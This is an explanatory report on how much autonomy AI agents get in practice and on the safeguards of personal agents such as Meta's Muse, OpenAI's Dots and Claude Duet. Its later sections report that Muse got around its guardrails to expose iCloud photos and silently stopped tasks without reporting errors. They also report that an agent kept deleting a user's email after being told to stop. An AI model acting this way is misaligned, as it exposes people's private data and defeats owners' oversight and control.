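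An agent that checks a mailbox every 30 minutes may process every message in it, while a person might forward one after thinking about it. The difference is mainly one of scale, since people have always been able to share private messages, and email providers already process mail from people who aren't their customers.

### Whittaker's objection

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues that this problem is part of what makes agents useful. At the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, she imagined an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets, adds the date to a calendar and tells the user's friends. It would need access to the browser, a credit card, the calendar and the messaging app.

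Phones and computers normally protect personal data by keeping apps apart, so that a calendar app can't read Signal messages. An agent has to cross those boundaries to do its job. Signal's encryption doesn't help, because it protects messages between devices, and the agent reads them after the device has decrypted them. Whittaker also said the data would almost certainly go to a cloud server for processing, because sufficiently powerful models don't run on a phone.

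One way to protect personal data is to keep it on the user's own computer. OpenClaw can keep its program and files there, and Steinberger advertised it with the words "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." But OpenClaw is designed to work with outside models, and when it uses one, everything in the context leaves the computer. The developers tell users not to put secrets in a job's checklist, because its text can enter the prompt even if the file is stored privately. For the 100,000 users on Tencent's servers, the files were also stored outside their own computers.

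A user can also run the model locally, which addresses Whittaker's point about the cloud, but local models are less capable. OpenClaw's May documentation mentions one that can process about 32,000 tokens, less than a third of the conversation that a full heartbeat might send. Local models will improve, but a single program on the computer could still read every app's data.

*Confidential computing* would let people use a large model without trusting the company that runs it. The model runs on a server whose hardware isolates the data from the server's operator, and the user's device checks a cryptographic proof of which software is running before it sends anything. Apple announced a cloud service with similar aims, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data also exist, but they are still far too slow for large language models. Even with confidential computing,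 the agent must read the data, and it could reveal private details, such as a friend's divorce, in an email to someone else.

Narrow permissions come closest to answering the objection, because they reduce what the agent can see. OpenAI's meeting brief needs only read access to a mailbox and a calendar. But permission to read Gmail typically covers the whole mailbox, not just emails about today's meetings. The concert agent is harder to restrict, since it needs all four kinds of access Whittaker listed.

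A developer could still divide the concert task among sub-agents. One would read the friends' messages and return only "Saturday works". Another would buy the tickets, with access to that answer and the credit card but not the messages. This would restore some of the separation between apps but make the agent less useful, because the sub-agent buying the tickets wouldn't have the information that one of the friends can't stand the band.

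## How much autonomy do companies and developers give agents today?

Large companies are adopting agents quickly, but adoption figures are weak evidence of how much autonomy those agents have. In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about AI at their organisations. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22%, almost unchanged from the year before (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

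An organisation counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one department. Scaling is most common in IT, where only 12% of all respondents reported it. Nearly a third of respondents (32%) said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the features itself with coding agents. The effect on profits is less clear, as the share of respondents who credit AI with any contribution to operating profit has stayed at about 37%.

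McKinsey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". A company whose staff approve every step would still count as using agents. Researchers have studied how much autonomy agents have by asking developers, examining tool calls, counting downloads and reading product manuals, and their findings seem to conflict.

### How far do companies' agents run before a person steps in?

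For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and collected 306 survey responses from agent developers between April and November 2025. The main survey results use only the 86 responses about systems in regular use or on trial with real users. Every question was optional, so most percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

The best-known result is that 68% of these agents run for at most ten steps before they need input from a user, and 47% for at most four. Sixty people answered that question, so the percentages represent about 41 and 28 systems. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure would run from about 56% to 80%. Two other percentages reported alongside it are based on smaller samples. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams (70%) use ready-made models without further training,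 and 23 of 31 survey respondents (74%) rely on people to evaluate the agent's work.

The question about steps also doesn't distinguish an agent that stops because it needs permission from one that stops because it has finished. The invoice agent pays a €480 bill in six turns without anyone approving the payment, and its developer could reasonably tick "ten or fewer". The 68% is therefore good evidence that most runs are short, but weaker evidence that people control what happens during them. The 74% has a similar problem, because a developer who has an expert review some of the agent's answers after the fact could count as relying on human evaluation.

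The interviews provide stronger evidence that companies restrict their agents. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent built for insurance work always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, and the model decides only how to do each part. By Schluntz and Zhang's distinction, some of these systems are closer to workflows than to agents. Six teams let their agents read but not change anything. One of these agents investigates computer outages and proposes a repair, which engineers carry out. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach the company's real systems.

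The teams said they accepted less capable agents in return for more reliable ones. The survey fits this explanation, since agents that run for tens of steps or without any limit are more common in the full set of responses, which includes prototypes and research projects, than among released agents. This may be because developers reduce an agent's autonomy before releasing it, or because the more autonomous prototypes never become good enough to release.

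Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks and events for agent developers, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The sample probably represents experienced teams in 2025 better than it represents small firms that have only just connected an agent to their email.

### How often is a person involved in a tool call?

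A model provider can observe behaviour that developers might not report in a survey. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Claude classified each call after reading it in context. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

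The 73% is probably too high, so Anthropic treats it as an upper bound. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates online comments has text from a person in its context, but that person isn't supervising it. Claude may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work in a separate program that Anthropic can't see.

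People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says this is likely because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. So agents tend to get more freedom on tasks where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

Claude also scored the calls for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Many groups scored high for autonomy and low for risk. Agents that checked the health of a computer system during heartbeats like OpenClaw's scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Agents that watched email and alerted someone to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, which seems low for agents that can lose money. Anthropic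 considers the scores useful only for comparing actions. It also can't tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest calls, such as attempts to steal login keys, came from security tests.

### How many actions is 0.8%?

In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% comes to about 8,000 irreversible actions. Consider a company with 1,000 employees, each with an agent that makes 200 tool calls a day. If the same share applies, the number of irreversible actions per day is

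1,000 × 200 × 0.008 = 1,600,

or 400,000 in a year of 250 working days. If one in a thousand of these is a mistake, the company has 400 mistakes a year that it can't undo. Most would be minor, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, but a few could be payments to the wrong account.

The two percentages are not enough to work out how many of the 1,600 irreversible actions take place without a person. That would require a breakdown of who approved them. If people were absent from irreversible calls as often as from other calls, the number would be 432 a day, or 27%. The real number could be much lower, because developers have good reason to require approval for these actions in particular. It could also be higher, since 73% is an upper bound on human involvement.

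The percentage also depends heavily on what else agents are doing. The invoice agent makes five tool calls to pay a bill, and one of them is a transfer, so 20% of its calls are irreversible if the bank won't reverse a payment. If the owner also uses a coding agent that makes 495 calls she can undo, the share drops to one call in 500, or 0.2%, but the transfer is no safer. The irreversible share could therefore fall for years while the number of irreversible actions rises. Anthropic sampled individual calls, which it acknowledges gives extra weight to long jobs such as repeated edits to code.

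### What changes as people gain experience?

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. It measured the length of each *turn*, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which has hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within weeks. New users with smaller tasks may have caused the fall.

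Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model can do the same unsupervised work in less time, and several sub-agents working at once can shorten a turn while taking more actions.

Approval settings are more direct evidence of how much autonomy users give agents. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

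This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove that experience changed anyone's habits. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have wanted automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

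Not every interruption is a sign of careful supervision. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, but 17% of interruptions happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Interruptions are also of limited use for actions that take effect at once, since a user who sees a deletion command may have less than a second to stop it.

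An agent can also involve a person by asking a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asked for approval or confirmation in 11%. Some human involvement therefore depends on the model detecting when it needs help, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

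Anthropic uses these results to argue that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, and the evidence comes mainly from programming, where users can test the result. The argument is weaker for an agent that sends payments while its owner is asleep and can't intervene in time.

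More recent data confirm heavy use of Claude Code but contain less information about who approves its actions. In a report based on about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that users averaged 20 hours a week. It also reported that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Are people giving agents more tools that change things?

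Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied what agents can do by looking at the tools that developers publish for them (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into tools that read data, tools that help with reasoning, and tools that act on something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81% of the labels.

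Stein estimates that the share of use going to tools that act rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the increase came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose even more, from 21% to 71%.

However, Stein couldn't see anyone using the tools. He estimated use from downloads through npm and a similar library, PyPI, and found download figures for 3,854 of the servers. He then counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. This gives servers with many tools a large influence on the result. Suppose that people download two servers:

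| Server | Downloads | Tools that read | Tools that act | Estimated uses: reading | Estimated uses: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Browser control | 200 | 2 | 18 | 400 | 3,600 |

In this example, tools that act account for 3,600 of 6,000 estimated uses, or 60%, although five out of six downloads were of a server that can't change anything. The estimate would be the same even if nobody had clicked a button through the browser server. If that server's developer had combined its 18 acting tools into one, the share would have fallen to 200 out of 2,600, or about 8%, with no change in what agents could do.

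Automated systems can inflate these download counts, as they can OpenClaw's, but the counts also miss some use. A server that someone installs once and uses for a year counts as one download. The data leave out the ready-made connectors in chat assistants and many servers that run remotely. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. As a check, he compared them with usage counts from Smithery, an online directory of MCP servers. Software and IT tools made up 80% of use there, compared with 90% of downloads, so the download data lean somewhat towards programmers.

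A change from 27% to 65% is still too large to dismiss, especially since Stein applied the same method throughout. It most likely means that developers have become more interested in agents that act. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so tools that read probably gained users too.

The increase doesn't show that agents act without human approval more often, since the same browser tool works with or without human approval. Most of these actions, such as editing a file, clicking a link or logging in, aren't dangerous. But riskier tools are also becoming more common. The number of servers Stein found that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

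### What do commercial products allow?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 products on Feng's five-level scale, using documentation, demonstrations and other public information from before the end of 2025. How much autonomy a product allows depends a lot on its type.

The 12 products built around a chat window usually operate at levels 1 to 3. The agent does one set of actions, then waits for the user's next message, although a research mode in the same product can reach level 5. The five products that control a browser or device operate mostly at levels 4 to 5, and some give the user no way to steer them during a task. The other 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The platform assists at levels 1 to 2 while a person designs an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, started by a new email or a change in a database.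 On one such platform, HubSpot's Breeze, actions need approval by default, but customers can let automatically triggered agents act without it.

The ratings show how much autonomy products allow, which may overstate how much customers give them. Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version that a customer could easily set up, and they left out products below level 2. A level 5 platform keeps its rating even if a company that buys it leaves every approval switched on. The researchers also didn't test whether the agents behaved as documented.

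Companies disclose much less about safety than about features. Only four of the 30 products had a *system card*, a published report on a system's tests and risks, that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the Index's case studies counts two.) The researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 products, and no information about outside testing for 23. Some companies may have run tests without publishing them. A customer can't rely on tests of the underlying model alone, because the harness also affects what an agent does.

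### Why do the figures seem to disagree?

The studies count different things, so a high number in one can be consistent with a low number in another.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Main result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Deployed systems, as described by their developers | April–November 2025 | 68% run for at most ten steps before user input | How long agents run before they need a user |
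| Anthropic, API | Individual tool calls | Late 2025–early 2026 | 73% appear to involve a person | Who is involved in actions |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Turns and sessions in one product | September 2025–February 2026 | Full automatic approval in over 40% of experienced users' sessions | Who approves coding actions |
| Stein | Downloads, multiplied by tools per server | November 2024–February 2026 | Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% | What agents can change |
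| Staufer and colleagues | Products, as documented | To the end of 2025 | Browser agents at levels 4 to 5 | How much autonomy products allow |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People answering for their organisations | May–June 2026 | 40% at large organisations report scaling agents | How widely companies use agents |

Studies that measure different things can produce different but correct results for the same company. For example, a hypothetical company has ten agents. Nine answer questions from staff, each making 100 tool calls a day and returning to a person after a few steps. The tenth writes code and makes 9,100 calls a day with automatic approval. A survey of systems would show that 90% of the company's agents work closely with people, while a sample of its 10,000 daily tool calls would show a person involved in only 9%. A researcher reading the coding agent's manual would give it a high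 autonomy level, and McKinsey would record one organisation that uses agents.

The studies' dates explain less of the disagreement. A few months can matter, since the longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length in about three months. But Pan and colleagues were still collecting data in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic was already recording those turns. The typical cases in the two studies are similar, since a median turn of 45 seconds would rarely leave time for a long run of actions. High-autonomy cases are a minority of systems and turns, and they are easy to miss in a study that reports only typical cases.

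### Could agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic thinks that agents can handle more autonomy than they are given in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, by contrast, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

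The five hours are how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran, so comparing them doesn't establish a gap. An agent that works quickly could do five hours of human work in 20 minutes. Anthropic says the figures aren't directly comparable, but it still presents them as evidence that people give models less freedom than they could handle.

Its other evidence is better. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. If only the models' abilities had been limiting agents, each release should have produced a jump. This suggests that users were learning to trust the agent with longer tasks, or that improvements to the harness were helping. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. So these users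 gave the agent more freedom without getting worse results. However, they know the product unusually well, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

Such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. A model that succeeds half the time can be useful to a programmer who runs tests and throws away the failures, but Pan and colleagues found that most other agents lack such a quick check. The team behind the insurance agent, for example, may learn of an error only when the company loses money or a patient's approval comes late. The invoice agent's owner might likewise discover that it had paid the wrong account only when the supplier asked for its money. When checking is this slow, it makes sense to stop an agent after a few steps, even if it could usually have continued correctly.

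## Are companies selling agents that act on people's personal data?

Yes, in the autumn of 2026 three large AI companies launched personal agents that do much of what OpenClaw does but need no technical setup. Meta released Muse on 8 September, OpenAI released Dots on 29 September, and Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). Each agent has its own computer and browser in the company's cloud, so it can keep working while the user's laptop is closed.

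Google's competing product is Gemini Spark, described as "your 24/7 personal AI agent". The Indian Express also mentions Apple's redesigned Siri and an agent from Instinct, a start-up that raised $1 billion in its latest funding round. Spark's description would fit any of these products, and none of the four questions can be answered from it.

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have given fairly specific descriptions of how Muse, Dots and Duet are supposed to behave. These appear in Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). The descriptions aren't proof that the agents behave that way.

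| | Muse (Meta) | Dots (OpenAI) | Claude Duet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | A message from the user, or a change in something it is monitoring | A message or call from the user; between tasks, it looks for useful work by itself | A message from the user, a morning briefing, or a check every few hours |
| Which accounts can it read? | Those the user connects, such as Google Workspace, Apple Health and Instagram | Those the user connects, from more than 4,000 apps at launch | Those the user connects, from more than 6,000 apps |
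| What may it do alone? | "Low-risk" tasks, and tasks the user has already authorised | Read-only research, and other actions that its rules allow and an automatic review passes | Briefings and drafts, and other actions that an approval classifier passes |
| What needs the user's consent? | Sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something | Whatever OpenAI's built-in rules or the user's own rules reserve for approval | Sending messages (perhaps only sensitive ones), signing documents and deleting things; every payment and every new account |
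| What is barred even with consent? | Meta's announcement names nothing | Changing a password, which the user has to do | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, and using someone else's account |
| Who can get it? | Adults in the United States, from 8 September 2026; free, or $20 or $100 a month for heavier use | Pro, Business Premium and some Enterprise customers in selected markets, from 29 September 2026; Plus subscribers later | Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, from 21 October 2026, through a waitlist |

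### Preparing an action and completing it

An agent *prepares* an action if it does everything except the step that affects the outside world, and *completes* the action if it takes that step too. Much of the advertising for personal agents doesn't make clear which of these the agent does. For example, "Muse sends your emails" could mean that it writes them and waits, or that it also sends them.

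In OpenAI's favourite example of a Dot at work, a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. His Dot noticed this on its own, prepared the invoice, asked him about it and sent it once he had approved it. While a Dot looks for useful work in the background, its connected apps are read-only, and it can't send messages or control a browser. These limits, like those of a read-only Gmail token, don't depend on the prompt, and OpenClaw's timer has no such limits.

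The tester still relied on his Dot's research. If the publication had already paid him through an account the Dot couldn't read, the invoice would have looked just as correct, and he might well have approved it.

Outside background research, a Dot can complete some actions on its own. Users write rules for which actions the Dot may take without approval, which need approval and which are forbidden. OpenAI also lets users set permissions for each connected account, even within the same app, so a user could let a Dot send email from a work account but only read email in a private one. An automatic review then checks any action that might affect an account or share information against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements.

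It is harder to tell how much Duet completes on its own. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) quotes launch text describing an agent "designed to ask before it sends a message". Five days after the launch, Help Net Security's summary of Anthropic's safeguards mentioned approval only for "potentially sensitive messages". If Duet asks before sending any message, it only prepares emails for a person to approve. But if it asks only about sensitive ones, software decides which those are and the rest can go out without anyone reading them, so Duet would handle routine correspondence autonomously from end to end. The summary may just be imprecise, but this difference matters most for someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox.

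Duet's rules on money are clearer. An owner must approve each purchase, regardless of any earlier permission. Duet then pays with a virtual card from Link, a digital wallet built by the payments company Stripe. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*, Duet can also send invoices and issue refunds through Stripe. It is unclear whether an owner must also approve each refund, which takes money out of a business just as a purchase does.

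The invoice agent from the first section, which pays a €480 bill while its owner is busy elsewhere, would therefore not work on Duet as described. Duet could read the bill, look up earlier payments and prepare a new one, but the owner would have to approve it. Muse would normally ask for approval too. Whether Dots would ask depends on which purchases, if any, the rules let a user exempt from approval.

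Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that users can give Muse permission in advance for a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta also advertises that Muse can negotiate a better price for a used car. An owner who had to approve every message to every buyer would be doing much of the haggling herself, so a permission for the whole sale would be convenient, but it would also let Muse agree to things she hadn't seen. Meta says Muse checks before "sensitive actions like sending an email", but it isn't obvious how far a broader permission overrides this.

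People who see many approval requests start to approve them without reading, so all three companies have a reason not to ask too often. Instead of asking more often, OpenAI relies on rules and an automatic review, Anthropic on a classifier and a short list of bans, and Meta on a second agent.

### How Muse's Sentinel works

Each Muse user gets a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs on Meta's servers and is isolated from other users' machines. It holds the agent, the user's data and the logins for connected services. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine, but the operating software keeps the two agents separate. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel lets it through. Sentinel can allow an action Muse proposes, block it or refer it to the user.

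Suppose an owner asks Muse to answer Harlow Print, the supplier threatening to stop deliveries over a disputed invoice. Muse first needs to read the earlier emails. Sentinel would presumably allow this because the owner has given Muse permission to read her mailbox. Muse then drafts a reply and requests to send it. If she has granted only read access, Sentinel should block the email. If she has also granted permission to send, Sentinel would probably ask her to approve the email, since Meta counts sending email as sensitive. Once she agrees, the software takes the login from secure storage and sends the message without giving Muse the password.

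This design has an advantage over the simple loop in the second section, where the approval check covers only the calls that a programmer thought to route through it. Everything Muse sends out has to pass Sentinel, even a web search. A search can also reveal private information, for instance if it names someone's illness.

Hiding the password from Muse prevents it from leaking the password or typing it into a fake website. The larger problem remains, because Muse can still act inside an account once the software has logged in, and could, for example, delete the wrong emails.

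The main uncertainty is how reliable Sentinel is. Meta calls it an agent, which suggests that a language model makes at least some of its decisions, and a model can misjudge an action in ways that a comparison of two numbers can't. Some mistakes would also be hard for any checker to detect. For example, if the owner asks Muse to email her accountant and it attaches bank statements from the wrong year, the recipient, purpose and type of document all look right.

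Separate machines don't protect users from Meta either. By default, Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they opt out. Meta says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, but Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that purchases could "indirectly" influence the ads people see. Meta has promised a version for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. If it works as described, it would answer part of Whittaker's objection about data in the cloud, but the agent would still read everything.

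Anthropic uses a separate classifier to check Duet's outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive details. It has also told Duet never to share login details, government identification numbers, or full card and bank account numbers, even if the user asks. Taken literally, this would stop Duet from emailing an invoice that includes the account number a customer should pay into, although a Stripe payment link would avoid the problem. Duet needs explicit consent to share health and financial details, and an instruction to send them can count as consent. Anthropic admits that during the preview the checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages.

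Removing information from these agents is harder than giving it to them. If a Duet user disconnects her mailbox, Duet can't read new email, but it keeps what it has already stored until she resets its memory. Muse users can ask it to forget a particular fact. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* found that users can ask a Dot not to use something but can't delete individual memories, so they have to delete the whole Dot to clear what it has retained. A friend whose dietary restrictions or divorce ended up in any of these agents' memories can't use these controls to remove the information.

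### The delay and the faults that Meta's staff described

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company delayed Muse's launch in April to make the agent more secure. He said the extra work had allowed it to "hit the minimum bar we needed to".

Reuters also saw posts in which Meta employees described their own tests of Muse, some from the week of the launch. The results were mixed, according to the agency's report, which Republic World published as *Meta Launches New AI Agent That Can Access Other Apps*. One employee found Muse so useful for travel arrangements that it became "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia.

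Another user had asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. The agent got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. It is unclear who could see them, so it is hard to say whether Sentinel failed or the photos never passed through it. Either way, a separate virtual machine wouldn't have helped, because it protects one user's data from other users' agents but doesn't limit what an agent does with data it already has.

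A third employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly. The agent stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without reporting them, and sometimes switched off the monitoring for no apparent reason. These faults don't expose private information, but they undermine the main reason for having a background agent. A user who believes the agent is checking stops checking herself, and when she hears nothing, she assumes there are no tickets yet. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also complained that he kept getting logged out, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

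Meta didn't respond when Reuters asked about these incidents. Shah replied in general terms that it is "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake" and that Meta had designed every part of the system to be as safe, secure and private as possible. In its launch material, the company says that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but that it expects the safeguards to make them less frequent and less damaging.

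The posts are too few to show how often Muse fails. Staff testing an unfinished product are supposed to look for faults, and Meta may have fixed some of these before the public got access. The posts are still better evidence than the launch announcement, because the staff who wrote them had little reason to make the product look worse than it was.

In simulated work environments with the default policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra, the model underlying Dots, produced outcomes that OpenAI classed as misaligned 3% of the time, compared with 8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure Dots itself, and the tests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users shouldn't expect a 3% rate. But a Dot that works around the clock will encounter many more situations than a chatbot does, so misaligned outcomes can still add up even at a low rate per task. The day before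 it launched Dots, OpenAI said it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model wasn't reliable enough at staying within what users had authorised.

Anthropic says that its own staff tried to make Duet leak information, act without approval and follow malicious prompts, and that an outside firm with access to the source code looked for ways to break in. Readers would learn more about Duet's safety from how often these attempts succeeded than from a description of them.

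### How many people use them?

The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites this estimate and reports that the app rose to the top of the free charts in the United States and Canada.

That is a better sign of public interest than OpenClaw's download figures, but it isn't a count of users. Meta launched the service only in the United States, so some of the Canadian downloads may have come from people who couldn't use it yet. App downloads also leave out people who use Muse through WhatsApp or a website. The number of connected mailboxes and the share of actions that Sentinel lets through without asking would better show how many people let an agent act on their data.

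OpenAI's published figures are even further from measuring use of its agent, Dots. The company says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, which suggests how large the audience for Dots could become. At launch, individuals needed a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI began testing Dots with a small group of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, on 19 November and then opened it to all of them. It also opened Dots to eligible users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

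Anthropic is deliberately keeping Duet's user base small by admitting people gradually from its waitlist and aiming the product at professionals and small businesses. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet is worse at personal errands such as booking tickets, and that it can misread a conversation or misjudge what is urgent.

Purchases are the clearest case where the public evidence consists of company claims. All three agents can now buy things. Muse and Duet pay through Link, and Plus subscribers in the United States can let a Dot use ChatGPT's Wallet. Link covers eligible purchases by Muse against loss, damage and price drops, and offers free returns. The companies evidently expect people to shop through agents, but these arrangements don't establish that many people do.

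The cost of running an agent all day may also limit how much people use it. Duet's background checks count towards a user's subscription limits, and Anthropic warns that users may reach those limits sooner than with chat alone. That may be one reason Duet checks accounts only every few hours. If it checked every three hours, it would run eight times a day, compared with 48 times for OpenClaw's half-hourly timer. However, an urgent email could then wait nearly three hours before the user heard about it.

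### Shops, restaurants and airlines that block agents

Websites can block an agent even when its owner has given it every permission it needs. Shortly after Muse came out, Amazon blocked it from its shopping site, citing privacy and security risks. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Yelp and Delta Air Lines have moved to block agents from several AI companies over data scraping and breaches of their terms of service.

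The services have a reasonable complaint. If 10,000 people ask their agents to watch for the same concert tickets and each agent reloads the page once a minute, the site gets 14.4 million page loads a day. The same people checking by hand five times a day would load it 50,000 times. Agents would also take the best tables and tickets within moments of release, leaving few for people without agents.

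Commercial interests probably play a part too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that the company is in talks with other firms that want their agents to shop on Amazon. The company seems willing to accept agents on the right terms, and blocking Muse may strengthen its position in negotiations.

What an agent can do for its user depends partly on agreements between companies. Muse connects to OpenTable, so it can book tables at restaurants that use OpenTable. If it books at a restaurant that uses Resy, the user could lose her account. According to Shah, Muse can also write its own software to connect to a service, but this works only if the service has a public interface. He told Engadget that because of this ability, Muse "isn't really limited in what it can do". Amazon's block came within weeks of his remark.

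These blocks are easiest to enforce against agents that browse from a large company's cloud, because websites can learn to recognise traffic from those servers. They work less well against an agent in the owner's browser. OpenClaw can run this way, and Dots can control a user's PC if she connects it. Someone whose cloud agent can't get into Amazon may therefore switch to one that runs on her own computer. That agent would have access to her files, and there may be no equivalent of Sentinel to check what it sends.

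## Does human approval still work when agents act all day?

If an agent runs on its owner's computer with nothing like Meta's Sentinel to check it, the owner has to catch its mistakes. She can approve each action, approve a plan, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards. These methods prevent different kinds of harm and take different amounts of her time.

### What each kind of oversight can prevent

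*Approving each action* can stop any harmful step before it takes effect, including a payment that the bank won't reverse, but only if the owner reads and understands every request. If her agents make 200 tool calls a day and she spends ten seconds on each, approvals take her over half an hour. She also sees each action on its own, so she may not notice that the agent has split a large bill into two payments.

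*Approving a plan* replaces many small decisions with one. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). An owner who reads a plan to "pay the twelve open invoices" can take out the one she is disputing. But she can't object at that point to something that comes up only during the work, such as a new account number on the ninth invoice.

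*Watching and interrupting* can cut a long mistake short. An owner who sees an agent delete three useful emails can stop it before it deletes 3,000, but she can't stop a transfer that takes one second. Telling the agent to stop may also fail. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop message in a chat only adds text to the model's input, whereas a stop button in the harness can end the loop.

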